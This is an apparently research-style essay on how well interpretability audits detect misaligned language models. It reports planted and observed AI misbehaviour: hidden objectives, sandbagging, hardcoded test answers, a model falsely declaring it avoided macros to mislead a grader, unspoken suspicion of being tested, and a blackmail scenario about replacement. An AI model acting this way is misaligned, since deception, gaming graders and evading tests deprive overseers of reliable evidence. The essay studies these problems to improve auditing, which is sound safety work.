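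Suppose feature 1 is "deceiving the user" and feature 2, its neighbour in the pentagon, is "writing the progress report". An auditor who reads the connections will find a weight of 0.31 from deception to the report, even though that connection serves no function in the network.

Ignoring small weights doesn't always solve the problem, because real and spurious weights can overlap in size, as they seem to for the base64 feature that Bricken and colleagues studied. Olah and colleagues consider two more principled ways to separate them. One is to estimate what the weights would be if the features didn't have to share dimensions. The other is to delete each weight and measure how much worse the model becomes.

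Both take a great deal of computation, because the number of possible connections grows with the square of the number of features. Anthropic's researchers train dictionaries with tens of millions of features and worry that they may need billions. Thirty million features have 9 × 10¹⁴ possible connections, and a billion have 10¹⁸. Approximations that take less computation worked fairly well in toy models at finding the connections that matter most for average performance.

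But averages can hide rare connections, just as they hide rare features. In one comparison, Olah and colleagues counted a weight as real if deleting it increased the loss by more than 0.0001. Suppose a connection matters only for a backdoor that is active on one token in a billion, and deleting it increases the loss on that token by 10. The average loss rises by only 10⁻⁸, so under this test we would classify the connection as interference. A language model would need a different threshold, but any threshold on average loss could miss a sufficiently rare connection.

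It is also unclear whether auditors can ignore true interference weights. Olah and colleagues think auditors probably can when studying alignment, since these weights don't help the model and may even make it worse, but they aren't fully convinced. The weights still affect the model's output, and may be one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model misbehave. If an auditor counts interference weights, deception features will seem to take part in almost every computation. If the auditor ignores them, the claim that deception features take no part in a computation doesn't hold for inputs where the interference matters.

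### Segerie's objection

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie rejects the idea of checking features for danger in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023). A feature that responds to guns may belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognises dangerous objects. Segerie compares features to atoms, since knowing which atoms make up an object reveals little about how dangerous it is. He argues that high-level abilities or tendencies, such as hacking, sycophancy or situational awareness, make a model dangerous. Situational awareness probably draws on features for the date, the model's location and what its users need. None of these features is harmful in itself, and removing them would make the model less useful.

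He adds that some of a system's thinking may happen outside the network. If a model looks up a recipe and follows it, the network alone doesn't explain the model's behavior. A system could also become deceptive through interactions among its parts and with the world, even if no single part is dangerous.

The persona latents, which researchers found after Segerie wrote, are a partial answer. Emergent misalignment affects answers on many subjects, yet one direction can track and largely control it, so high-level behaviour sometimes has a simple counterpart in the features. But the loan model and the agent with the misleading notes are close to what Segerie had in mind, and the persona results don't help much with either.

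Another reply is that an auditor can check whether a feature is active where it shouldn't be, such as a "concealment" latent during a routine progress report, without having to call the feature good or bad in itself. The monitoring version of the safety case takes this approach. Segerie would probably respond that this starts to look like ordinary testing, because researchers almost always begin interpretability experiments by writing prompts. That is largely true, but the results with 5% bad data show that features can provide additional information even when the model passes a test.

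The dependence on prompts is a more serious problem when a model has never had a chance to act on a disposition. Segerie quotes the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, who argues that a deceptively aligned model need not be thinking about deception. A model that has never had a chance to seize power needn't have a plan for doing so, just as a factory cleaning robot needn't have a plan for finding itself in a jungle. It might still seize power if it could. Auditors would see no sign of this in its features during ordinary use, so they would have to stage a convincing opportunity to have any chance of detecting it.

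## How audits perform on planted and real misbehaviour

Researchers can measure how well auditors perform without first settling whether every kind of misalignment shows up in features. They give auditors a model organism without revealing its fault and count how often the auditors find it. Auditors have found many planted faults since 2025, but their success has seldom depended on sparse autoencoders.

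### A model that learned its grader's weaknesses

The best-known test is in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The audited model tries to please its reward model, the system that scores a model's answers during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude Haiku 3.5, describe the training. The model was first trained on synthetic documents about a fictional University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as liking recipes with chocolate and disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these and to conceal that it was doing so.

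Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four human teams that audited the original model found its hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success depended crucially on access to the training data, which included the documents about the Oxford paper.

A human team can't repeat an audit once it knows the answer, so Anthropic researchers later gave the same task to language-model agents. The agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but they failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford paper. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues see two worrying explanations. The SAE may have helped mainly by finding incriminating documents, or SAEs may miss concepts that are rare in their training data or that a model infers from hints across many documents.

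In either case, the auditors needed the right text in the dictionary's training data. A developer could include all of the model's own training data, at great expense. An outside auditor often has no access to that data, and a fault that arises by accident may not be described in any document.

### Translating activations into text

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which replace the SAE's list of latents with a few paragraphs of English. An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser writes a description of an activation h, and the reconstructor produces an activation ĥ from the description alone. Training adjusts both parts to reduce the average squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards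 descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions.

For example, suppose a model has processed the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and is already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". A description of its activation at the end of the first line should allow a better reconstruction if it includes this plan than if it mentions only a rhyming poem. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a description of Claude Opus 4.6's activation did include the plan. They changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description, reconstructed activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's own activation. With enough steering, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and most often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", though some of its lines were garbled.

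The training objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. Untrained verbalisers write nonsense, so the researchers first fine-tuned both parts of the NLA on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5. After this, the NLA explained about 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and the main training raised that to 60–80%. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words rather than in a private code between the two parts.

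A more immediate problem is that NLAs produce false claims. Given a text about Korean historical records, one NLA named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred over several neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. The researchers could measure this rate only for claims about the input text, since nobody can directly check claims about the model's internal reasoning.

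They then had an auditing agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, investigate the model that exploits its reward model. They trained an NLA and an SAE on generic text with nothing about the Oxford paper. Without access to the target's training data, the agent found the root cause about 12% of the time with the NLA and under 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, ran the NLA on the response, and found descriptions that referred to known reward-model biases. The SAE revealed latents for individual biases, including one for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The SAE didn't reliably help even when the agent could search all the training data.

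An auditor can partly make up for a success rate as low as 12% by running the agent more than once. If runs were independent, ten runs would have a 72% chance of at least one success, compared with 26% at a success rate of 3%. However, runs on the same model probably fail for some of the same reasons, and someone would still have to recognise the correct report among the wrong ones.

Several details of the test favoured NLAs. To win, the agent had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited documented biases, not just list the habits. NLAs helped with this but didn't significantly increase the number of habits the agent found. The NLA also began as a copy of the target, so it already had some knowledge of the Oxford paper from the target's training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a verbaliser could infer things that aren't in the activation it describes. The choice of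 layer also mattered, since NLAs trained on a layer two thirds of the way through the model mentioned specific biases but not reward models.

In some conditions, agents did best with a much simpler strategy, searching only the pretraining documents. They did better than agents that could search all the training data, which assumed that misalignment must have come from later training and mostly searched there. The agents limited to pretraining documents often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford paper almost immediately. NLAs gave these agents no benefit and were close to being a distraction.

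### Fifty-six models to audit

All these results concern one fault, which the researchers instilled in one way. AuditBench, a benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues, varies both the fault and the training method. Its main models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B trained to act as a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Half learned their behaviour from example conversations and half from 40,000 synthetic documents describing it. Each model then received one of two kinds of training not to confess. The stronger kind, called KTO, also penalised examples of confessing.

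The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to give ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran 16 audits per model with each tool, so each single-tool row of the table covers 896 audits.

| Extra tool | Audits that found the behaviour |
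|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Writing the start of the target's answer, having it write the user's message, or having it continue raw text | 34.5–35.0% |
| The first of these, with a helper model generating many prompts | 51.6% |
| The second, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| The third, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

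SAEs provided little benefit on any type of target. Tools that use the model's internals did best on models that had learned from documents and were trained less strongly against confessing. On those models, five such tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. With the stronger training against confessing, they made the agent slightly worse on average.

The one clear success for SAEs involved a model that criticises AI regulation when specific legislation comes up. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 audits without extra tools and in 8 of 16 with the SAE. With the SAE, the agent saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, so it kept asking about policy until the bias appeared. But prompting with a helper model found the behaviour in 15 of 16 audits. The researchers had also used the model with the regulation bias while tuning the SAE tool, which may have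 improved the SAE result.

The SAE might have performed better in a different setup. It was trained on the original Llama model, before the researchers added the hidden behaviours, and the agent saw only latents that were active on 50 fixed prompts. Some behaviours appear only in particular situations. For example, one model hides messages about AI welfare in its output only when it treats the task as generating synthetic data, so questions about its goals are unlikely to activate a latent for this. An agent would have a better chance of finding such a latent if it could run the SAE on prompts of its own choosing.

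### Why good evidence didn't always help

Sheshadri and colleagues found that a tool could reveal useful evidence without improving the agent's success rate, which they call the tool-to-agent gap. For example, one model cheats on programming problems by hardcoding the answers to test cases. The SAE showed latents for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a strong hint, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and never tested for hardcoded answers.

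An auditor can easily see that the latents fit hardcoding once someone suggests it, but would find it much harder to think of hardcoding from the latents alone, because the same latents would be active in any model that was good at programming. Even with accurate labels for the latents, the auditor still has to come up with the right hypothesis.

Some tools also led the agent to rely less on methods that worked. Four of the models had a hidden concern for animal welfare, which the agent identified in 60 of 64 audits without extra tools but in only 37 with the Petri summaries. When the agent read the summaries, it asked the target about a third as many questions, and in half of those audits it used the questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Models steered towards honesty often confessed to faults they didn't have.

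Agents also failed to use the tools they had, never trying raw text completion in two thirds of the audits that offered it. The versions with a helper model did better largely because they generated varied prompts without relying on the agent. A more capable auditor than Claude Haiku 4.5, which is far from the strongest model now available, would probably close some of this gap. That could change the comparison between SAEs and prompting, although a better auditor would also make better use of prompting.

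No tool did well on every type of model. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest type, which learned from documents and received the weaker training against confession. It was 22.2% on the hardest type, which learned from conversations and received the stronger training. On that type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse than chat. Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which type most resembles a future misaligned model.

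### An auditing game with innocent models

A fair test of auditing needs some models without faults, because an auditor who flags every model would otherwise get a perfect score. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game that included such models. The UK AI Security Institute ran it with researchers from the safety organisation FAR.AI and from Anthropic. A red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged (hid their abilities during tests), and a blue team had to work out which ones.

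Each sandbagger underperformed unless its prompt contained a password. The password let the red team prove that the model still had the ability, since it had to raise the model's score on some test by at least ten percentage points. The innocent models could lose no more than five points in performance, but they could have odd habits, such as switching languages or overusing double negatives, which the red team added to confuse the blue team.

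The blue team spent 160 person-hours on the first phase, using transcripts, prompts and linear probes for deception. It classified one of the five models correctly, catching one sandbagger, missing the other and accusing all three innocent models. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. It got two right, one fewer than if it had called every model innocent.

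Probes correctly indicated deception in one sandbagging model on many tests, which was better than the blue team did from transcripts. But double negatives and other planted habits also triggered the probes. The blue team had trouble calibrating the probes and didn't know how far to trust them.

Training worked best, and one correct worked example from a test was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. The same training sometimes improved models that weren't sandbagging, so the blue team couldn't treat improvement alone as proof. This might not matter to a developer who only wants to know what a model can do, because the training reveals the ability in either case.

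The blue team didn't use SAEs during the game. The researchers tried them afterwards, when everyone knew which models were sandbagging. They list SAEs among the promising techniques but found no strong evidence that SAEs would have let the blue team win. Knowing the answer makes the test much easier, because a researcher can look for latents that separate two known groups. During the game, the blue team would have had to choose the latents first and then decide whether an unusual one indicated sandbagging or a harmless quirk.

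### Dictionaries against simple probes

The probes in the sandbagging game raise the question of whether feature audits are the best method when an auditor already knows what to look for. In that case, a probe trained on labelled examples may work better than a latent from a dictionary, and it takes far less compute to train.

In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that linear probes on raw activations detected harmful intent in users' requests better than probes built from SAE latents. The gap was most worrying on kinds of request that the training examples didn't cover. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority. Arora and colleagues likewise note that supervised methods often outperform sparse dictionaries. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on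 labelled examples.

These comparisons are not quite fair to dictionaries, since the probe starts with labels. The main reason to build a dictionary was to find concepts nobody had thought to label, and a test on harmful requests can't measure that. But the comparisons do undermine the plan to use a dictionary's "deception" latent as an alarm. Developers who have enough examples of deception to check that such a latent works could usually train a probe on the same examples.

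### Comparing neurons before and after training

Shone and Dunlap look for hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. The comparison can start from the weights, so auditors don't need to guess a trigger phrase. It also doesn't use a dictionary, so auditors don't have to worry about whether the dictionary's training data was broad enough. They do need a copy of the model from before the fault appeared.

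Shone and Dunlap applied the comparison to models with backdoors, models with emergent misalignment, and cases of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though they don't mention it. Neurons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also conclude that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons' existing functions, which fits the earlier result that emergent misalignment strengthens an existing persona.

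Auditors have to judge a neuron by what it does as well as by what activates it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron that adds the name "John" for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of the texts that activate it doesn't mention John.

In the second half of their study, the researchers looked at a fault they had not planted. They examined 23 public models that other developers had trained to forget material useful for cyberattacks. The models' scores on a standard multiple-choice test of 1,987 questions had fallen towards chance. Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) reports that Shone and Dunlap then measured the probability each model gave to the text of each answer option. In 14 of the 23, the right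 answer still had the highest probability on most of the questions that the original model had answered correctly.

In some of the models, the forgetting procedure hid the knowledge without removing it. Certain neurons became 20 to 100 times more active on text about cybersecurity while staying weak on other text, and their output added noise that disrupted the answer. In some models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring random neurons did almost nothing.

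This study is one of the better examples of internal evidence correcting a misleading test. The neurons explained how the models had come to look safe, but the discovery that the knowledge remained came from measuring the models' output probabilities more carefully. The study didn't test whether any of the models could help someone carry out an attack.

### Explaining odd behaviour in production models

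Audits of models that a company intends to release differ from all these tests because nobody knows the right answer. Most of Anthropic's published cases begin with something odd in a transcript, which researchers then try to explain by examining the model's internals.

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian or another language to prompts entirely in English. In one such case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found NLA descriptions suggesting that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply, and before the prompt mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They suspected a mistake in the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

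This success is convincing because the researchers made a specific prediction from the internal evidence and then confirmed it in the data. They also doubt they would have thought to ask a trained question-answering tool whether the model believed the user was Russian.

In another case, which looked more like deception, testers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned a different number. NLA descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had noticed the discrepancy but hadn't planned to deceive anyone. A separate analysis of SAE features supported part of this explanation by showing that the model had worked out the answer before calling the tool and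 relied more on that result than on the tool's.

Here the SAE helped check an explanation that came from elsewhere. A deception alarm would have gone off in this case too, and someone would have had to decide whether a true answer with a missing disclosure warranted the alarm. The timing of the descriptions is reasonable evidence against a plan to deceive, but it is weaker than the evidence in the Russian example, because no training data could settle what the model intended.

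Claude Mythos Preview produced a less ambiguous example during training. The model was told to complete a task without macros, which are short commands that stand for longer ones. It used a macro anyway and set a variable in its script declaring that it had not. The NLA descriptions mentioned a grader and described the variable as a way to mislead it, but the model's written reasoning mentioned none of this. A careful reader could have caught the false declaration from the script alone, but would not have known that the model was thinking about how someone would grade it.

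### Suspicion that a model doesn't mention

The most important use of internal evidence in these audits is to detect whether a model suspects it is being tested. If it does, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence of how it will behave elsewhere. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes an experiment in which researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, edited models' written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed references to being tested and less common when they added them.

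Written reasoning can't reveal whether a model suspects a test if the model doesn't write its suspicion down. In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer named Kyle plans to replace it and that he is having an affair. Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail him, and its reasoning never mentioned a test in the transcript that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues present. The NLA descriptions referred to the situation as a constructed scenario and a safety evaluation.

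To measure this more widely, the researchers took 50 random tokens from each response and counted the model as suspicious if any of their descriptions referred to a test. By this measure, the model was suspicious in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, it never voiced any suspicion.

The 5% threshold matters because a rule that flags a transcript based on only one token out of 50 easily produces false alarms. If descriptions mentioned a test by mistake once in a thousand tokens, the rule would flag about 5% of transcripts. On ordinary coding work inside Anthropic, the rule flagged two of 50 transcripts (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

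The measure can also miss suspicion. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer transcripts than reading the model's reasoning did, probably because the model's open remarks about a test took up only a small part of a long response. If such a remark takes up 20 of 4,000 tokens, a random sample of 50 tokens would include any of it only about 22% of the time. Descriptions of the neighbouring tokens often didn't mention the suspicion either. Checking every token would help, but an NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so this is impractical for responses longer than about ten thousand tokens.

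Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers tested whether the NLA measure of suspicion changed as expected. Steering Opus 4.6 towards a direction associated with being tested raised the measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered it or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations in that experiment, though several differences were small enough to be noise. These results make it likely that NLAs detect real suspicion, but they don't establish how much suspicion there is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a reading of 20% doesn't mean the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time.

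Anthropic also uses steering to see what a model does when it is less suspicious of being tested. In the 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, suppressing directions related to being tested made some kinds of misbehaviour more common. For Opus 4.6, the auditors repeated nine alignment tests while steering the model away from suspicion by varying amounts. The model had shown almost no suspicion, spoken or unspoken, on six of the tests before steering. On the other three, its suspicion fell steadily as the steering increased.

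Developers can use this evidence to decide which test results to trust less and which tests to make more realistic. The evidence can also show that a low rate of misbehaviour is partly due to the model suspecting a test. But it can't replace behavioural tests, because a developer who learned that a model was suspicious in 20% of transcripts would still not know what it would have done in them if it had believed they were real.

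### What a success rate counts

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour, and the agent knows this from its instructions. It must offer ten guesses, and one correct guess counts as a success. The agent would presumably still offer ten guesses if a model had no hidden behaviour. The 58% for the best tool and the 12% for NLAs are therefore the shares of audits in which the agent could name a fault it knew was there. Neither figure measures how often the agent could tell a faulty model from a sound one, which is the detection rate an auditor needs.

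No one knows whether real faults would be easier or harder to find than planted ones. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that brief, narrow fine-tuning changes a small and readable part of a model, so their targets may be easier to audit than a model whose fault developed gradually throughout training. Taylor and colleagues think their sandbaggers may be harder to detect than accidental ones, because the red team trained them directly to fool the evaluators and the models did not need to reason about it in writing. They also decline to estimate detection rates from only ten models and one blue team.

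The sandbagging game came closest to asking auditors to clear a model, but the standard for doing so was low. To win, the blue team had to put the chance of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagger and at 50% or less for each innocent model. A model also counted as innocent if it had not lost much performance on the game's tests, so it could still have been pursuing a hidden aim that none of those tests covered.

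## How much confidence a clean audit justifies, and for how long

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a model should become less worried about it. How much less depends mostly on how worried the auditor was beforehand and on the audit's detection rate, and slightly on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of aligned models that the audit flags.

### From a detection rate to a probability

Suppose 10% of models of some kind are misaligned, and an audit has a detection rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 5%. Out of 1,000 such models, 855 of the 900 aligned ones pass, and so do 10 of the 100 misaligned ones. A model that passes therefore has a 10 in 865 chance of being misaligned, or about 1.2%.

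In general, if p is the chance of misalignment before the audit, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, Bayes' theorem gives

P(misaligned | clean) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table keeps the false-alarm rate at 5% and gives the chance of misalignment after a clean audit.

| Detection rate | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.93% | 9.3% | 48% |
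| 50% | 0.53% | 5.5% | 34% |
| 90% | 0.11% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.011% | 0.12% | 1.0% |

The 12% is the auditing agent's success rate with a natural language autoencoder. It gives a rough idea of how informative a weak audit is, though it isn't strictly a detection rate. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the model was misaligned would lower that to 9.3% after a clean audit, which shouldn't change a decision about releasing the model.

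The same weak audit is more informative when it flags a model. It flags 12 of the 100 misaligned models and 45 of the 900 aligned ones, so a flagged model has a 21% chance of being misaligned, about double the initial 10%. If the audit detected 90% of misaligned models, that chance would rise to 67%.

A clean audit also can't settle a disagreement about how likely misalignment was in the first place. Two people who start with 1% and 50% probabilities of misalignment and trust the same audit, with a 90% detection rate, end up at 0.11% and 9.5%. Their odds still differ by a factor of 99.

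### How many model organisms it takes

All of this assumes a known detection rate, but auditors have to estimate it, most obviously by counting how many model organisms they catch. In the safety case that Grosse sketched at Anthropic, the developers test their alarms on three organisms and catch all three. At 95% confidence, that result is still consistent with a miss rate of up to 63%, because an audit that misses 63% of misaligned models would catch three out of three about 5% of the time (0.37³ ≈ 0.05).

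More generally, n catches in a row support a miss rate below q at 95% confidence if (1 − q)ⁿ is at most 0.05.

| Miss rate to rule out | Catches in a row needed |
|---|---|
| 63% | 3 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These are upper limits on the miss rate, not best guesses. Someone who initially considered every detection rate equally likely would expect a rate of 80% after three catches. With a 10% prior probability of misalignment, a clean audit would then leave a 2.3% chance of it. But that result depends heavily on the initial assumption about detection rates, because three catches are too few to outweigh it.

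The test with 299 organisms is also hard to pass. An audit that misses exactly 1% of cases would catch all 299 only 5% of the time, and an audit would need a miss rate of about 0.23% to have an even chance of passing. If the test allows one miss, it takes 473 organisms to support the same claim. If the auditors respond to a miss by improving their procedure, they arguably have to start counting again, since the earlier catches are evidence about the old procedure.

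This calculation treats the organisms as independent draws from the population of misaligned models. AuditBench is large for the field, with 56 models. If auditors caught all 56 and the results were independent, the 95% limit on the miss rate would be about 5%. But the benchmark has only 14 behaviours, each instilled in four versions. If catching one version of a behaviour guaranteed catching the other three, the 56 results would count as only 14 independent results, and the limit would be 19%. The real limit would be between the two, since some versions are much harder to audit than others.

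A larger problem is that nobody knows how closely model organisms resemble misalignment that arises by itself. Suppose the audit can't detect a fifth of natural misalignment and catches 99% of the rest. With a 10% prior, a clean audit leaves a 2.4% chance of misalignment, almost all of it from the undetectable kind. The chance of undetectable misalignment rises slightly, from 2% to 2.3%, because the audit has ruled out some of the alternatives. Catching another thousand model organisms of the detectable kind would barely change the 2.4% figure.

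Grosse's sketch gives no explicit probabilities. Anthropic says that the confidence justified in each step could vary greatly depending on how research develops, and that developers will have to estimate the probabilities from evidence they don't have yet. I think leaving them out is right for a sketch, but a real safety case would need them, and it is hard to see how three model organisms could provide enough evidence to estimate them.

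### Whether a result survives further training

Developers often continue training a model after an audit, or build the next version from it. A clean result may then stop applying, either because the dictionary no longer describes the model well or because the new training has introduced a fault.

Grosse's developers can reuse one dictionary only if its features keep their meaning through post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The evidence from fine-tuning is mixed. Wang and colleagues tracked emergent misalignment in many fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o with a single dictionary, and Shone and Dunlap found that fine-tuning tends to reuse neurons' existing functions. Both results suggest that features often keep their meaning. But in AuditBench, a dictionary from the original Llama model helped little on the fine-tuned versions, though the fixed prompts may have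 been as much the reason as the dictionary. All of these experiments used short, narrow fine-tuning, so even the successes are weak evidence about full post-training, which can involve a great deal of reinforcement learning.

Even if the dictionary stayed perfectly stable, an old audit result wouldn't remain valid indefinitely. Suppose each update has a 2% chance of introducing misalignment, and the developers audit every update with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false-alarm rate. After a clean audit, there is still about a 0.2% chance that the update introduced misalignment. After 20 updates, all with clean audits, the chance that at least one introduced misalignment is about 4%. Auditing each version from scratch would help only if the new audit could catch misalignment that earlier audits had missed.

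A new generation of models is a much larger change than an update. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も*, a Japanese news summary, reports OpenAI's view that the grounds for trusting one generation may not be enough to trust a more capable one.

### Comparing versions with crosscoders

If auditing every version from scratch is too expensive, auditors could examine only what has changed. One tool for this is a crosscoder, which is like an SAE trained on two models at once. It converts both models' activations on the same text into one shared code z, and has a separate decoder for each model:

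ĥ(old) = D(old)z and ĥ(new) = D(new)z

Every latent therefore has two directions, one in each model. If a latent's direction is long in the new model and almost zero in the old one, the auditor concludes that only the new model has the feature. These features make a much shorter list to examine than a full dictionary.

The list can be misleading, however. Wu and Che cite recent analyses which found that the classic sparsity penalty creates latents that only appear to be specific to one model. Here is one way this could happen, using a penalty that charges λ for each unit of a direction's length. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in the new model and 0.1 in the old one, and its latent always has activity 1 when the feature is present. Training chooses the length x of the old model's direction to minimise

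(0.1 − x)² + λx

The minimum is at x = 0.1 − λ/2, or at zero once λ reaches 0.2. At λ = 0.2, the direction in the new model still has a length of 0.9. The feature would look completely new to the auditor, although the old model already had a weak version of it.

Someone investigating a fault needs to know whether fine-tuning created something new in the model or strengthened something already there. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning strengthened a persona that the model already had, and an auditor who thought the persona was new might look for its origin in the wrong training data. Designs that keep only the largest entries of the code avoid this penalty, which is one reason Wu and Che use such a design.

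### Reference feature atlases

Wu and Che's own method compares a new model with a panel of four models of similar size from different developers. They train one dictionary of 65,536 latents on the panel and interpret it once. To audit a fifth model, they fit only a linear decoder that predicts its activations from the panel's code. A second SAE then learns features from what this decoder fails to reconstruct.

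The code comes from the activations of the four panel models, not from those of the audited model. The atlas can therefore describe the audited model only in terms of what the panel models represent when they read the same text. If the audited model had a plan that none of the panel models shared, the auditor would have to find it in the part of the audited model's activations that the atlas doesn't explain.

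The atlas failed to explain 59% of the variance for Mistral and 73% for Qwen when these models were outside the panel, compared with 35% and 53% when they were in it. The variance outside the panel's coverage therefore includes a lot of ordinary differences between models as well as anything suspicious.

The second SAE nevertheless did well on planted faults. Wu and Che gave Mistral and Qwen three hidden objectives: promoting a fictional dessert brand, defending Ptolemaic epicycles (an ancient theory of planetary motion), and advocating belief in the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six paired runs, the planted objective was the top-ranked latent in the leftovers. Intervening while the model was running reduced the planted behaviour to zero and left matched controls unaffected. Wu and Che also tested an ordinary SAE and a crosscoder on Mistral, and neither ranked the planted objective first.

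These objectives are easy to recognise because the panel models are unlikely to promote the same dessert. A general tendency to mislead users would be less distinctive. The method would also treat a fault as normal if every panel model had it, which is plausible when developers train on similar data in similar ways.

Wu and Che also report an unplanted difference. In Qwen, the leftovers included features for text about emergency powers, suspending news media during unrest, and law-and-order arguments for giving individual rights less weight. Steering these features changed how Qwen framed political questions and how often it refused them, but did not affect its responses to 100 unrelated control prompts. They limit the claim to how Qwen compares with this panel on these prompts.

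A developer could use several earlier versions of its own model as the panel, so that the leftovers would mostly contain what the latest training added. This would suit an auditor who is mainly worried about the latest update, but it wouldn't help with a fault that has been there since the first version.

### Changes within a single task

A model's representations can also change while its weights stay fixed. Language models learn from their context, and Grosse worries that a long context might enable a model to reason strategically in ways that the learned features don't capture. If so, an audit of short conversations would be weak evidence about an agent that works for a week.

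*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) proposes a way to test this for explanations of neurons. The researcher invents a random process with hidden states, gives the model a list of recent observations from it, and asks for the next one. The model has to learn the pattern from the prompt to do well, because the process didn't exist when the model was trained. The researcher then checks whether existing explanations still predict what the neurons do.

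Suppose the process has three hidden states, and after 200 observations the model has inferred which state the process is probably in. No label written beforehand can refer to "state 2 of this process". Either some existing latents have temporarily taken on that meaning, or the dictionary doesn't capture the information. Similarly, an agent that has spent a week at a company might have learned which reviewers never read the logs, and the auditor would need to recognise that knowledge from latents with quite different labels.

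testingthewaters would also test explanations on nonsense text, system prompts and attempts to make a model misbehave, and suggests requiring that an explanation predict the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. This is a sensible standard for feature audits too. Auditors could meet part of it by collecting activations from late in long tasks and checking their labels on those, though they would still have to decide how long is long enough.

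### Why Grosse keeps the features out of training

The developers in Grosse's sketch have a general rule against training a model on any measurement that the safety case relies on, unless the case is designed to include such training. Under this rule, Grosse reasons, training gives the model no signal about which feature directions the developers monitor, and so doesn't encourage it to suppress them. A model could still suppress them if it could work out how to control its own activations without that signal, but Grosse considers this well beyond plausible abilities.

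Optimising a model against an internal detector can make the detector unreliable. If that happens, earlier estimates of its detection rate no longer apply. Keeping the features out of training also makes the alarms independent, as Amodei wanted for his scan.

Under the rule, developers would have to give up training on features to keep the test trustworthy, even if such training turned out to be a good way to improve a model's alignment. Grosse suggests that a weaker version of the rule might be enough, but doesn't say which one.

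### An isolated demand for rigor

Nanda agrees with Amodei that a deceptive model can say what its developers want to hear. But he calls the conclusion that developers should therefore rely on the model's internals an "isolated demand for rigor", because it applies a strict standard to behavioural tests but not to interpretability.

He doesn't think it could, even if models never tried to hide anything. Superposition and the errors in current tools already prevent very confident conclusions, and showing that a model has no deceptive circuit means proving a negative. More generally, he thinks people can rarely be very confident about any complex property of a complex system across unpredictable situations. He calls this a forecast about future research and isn't very sure of it.

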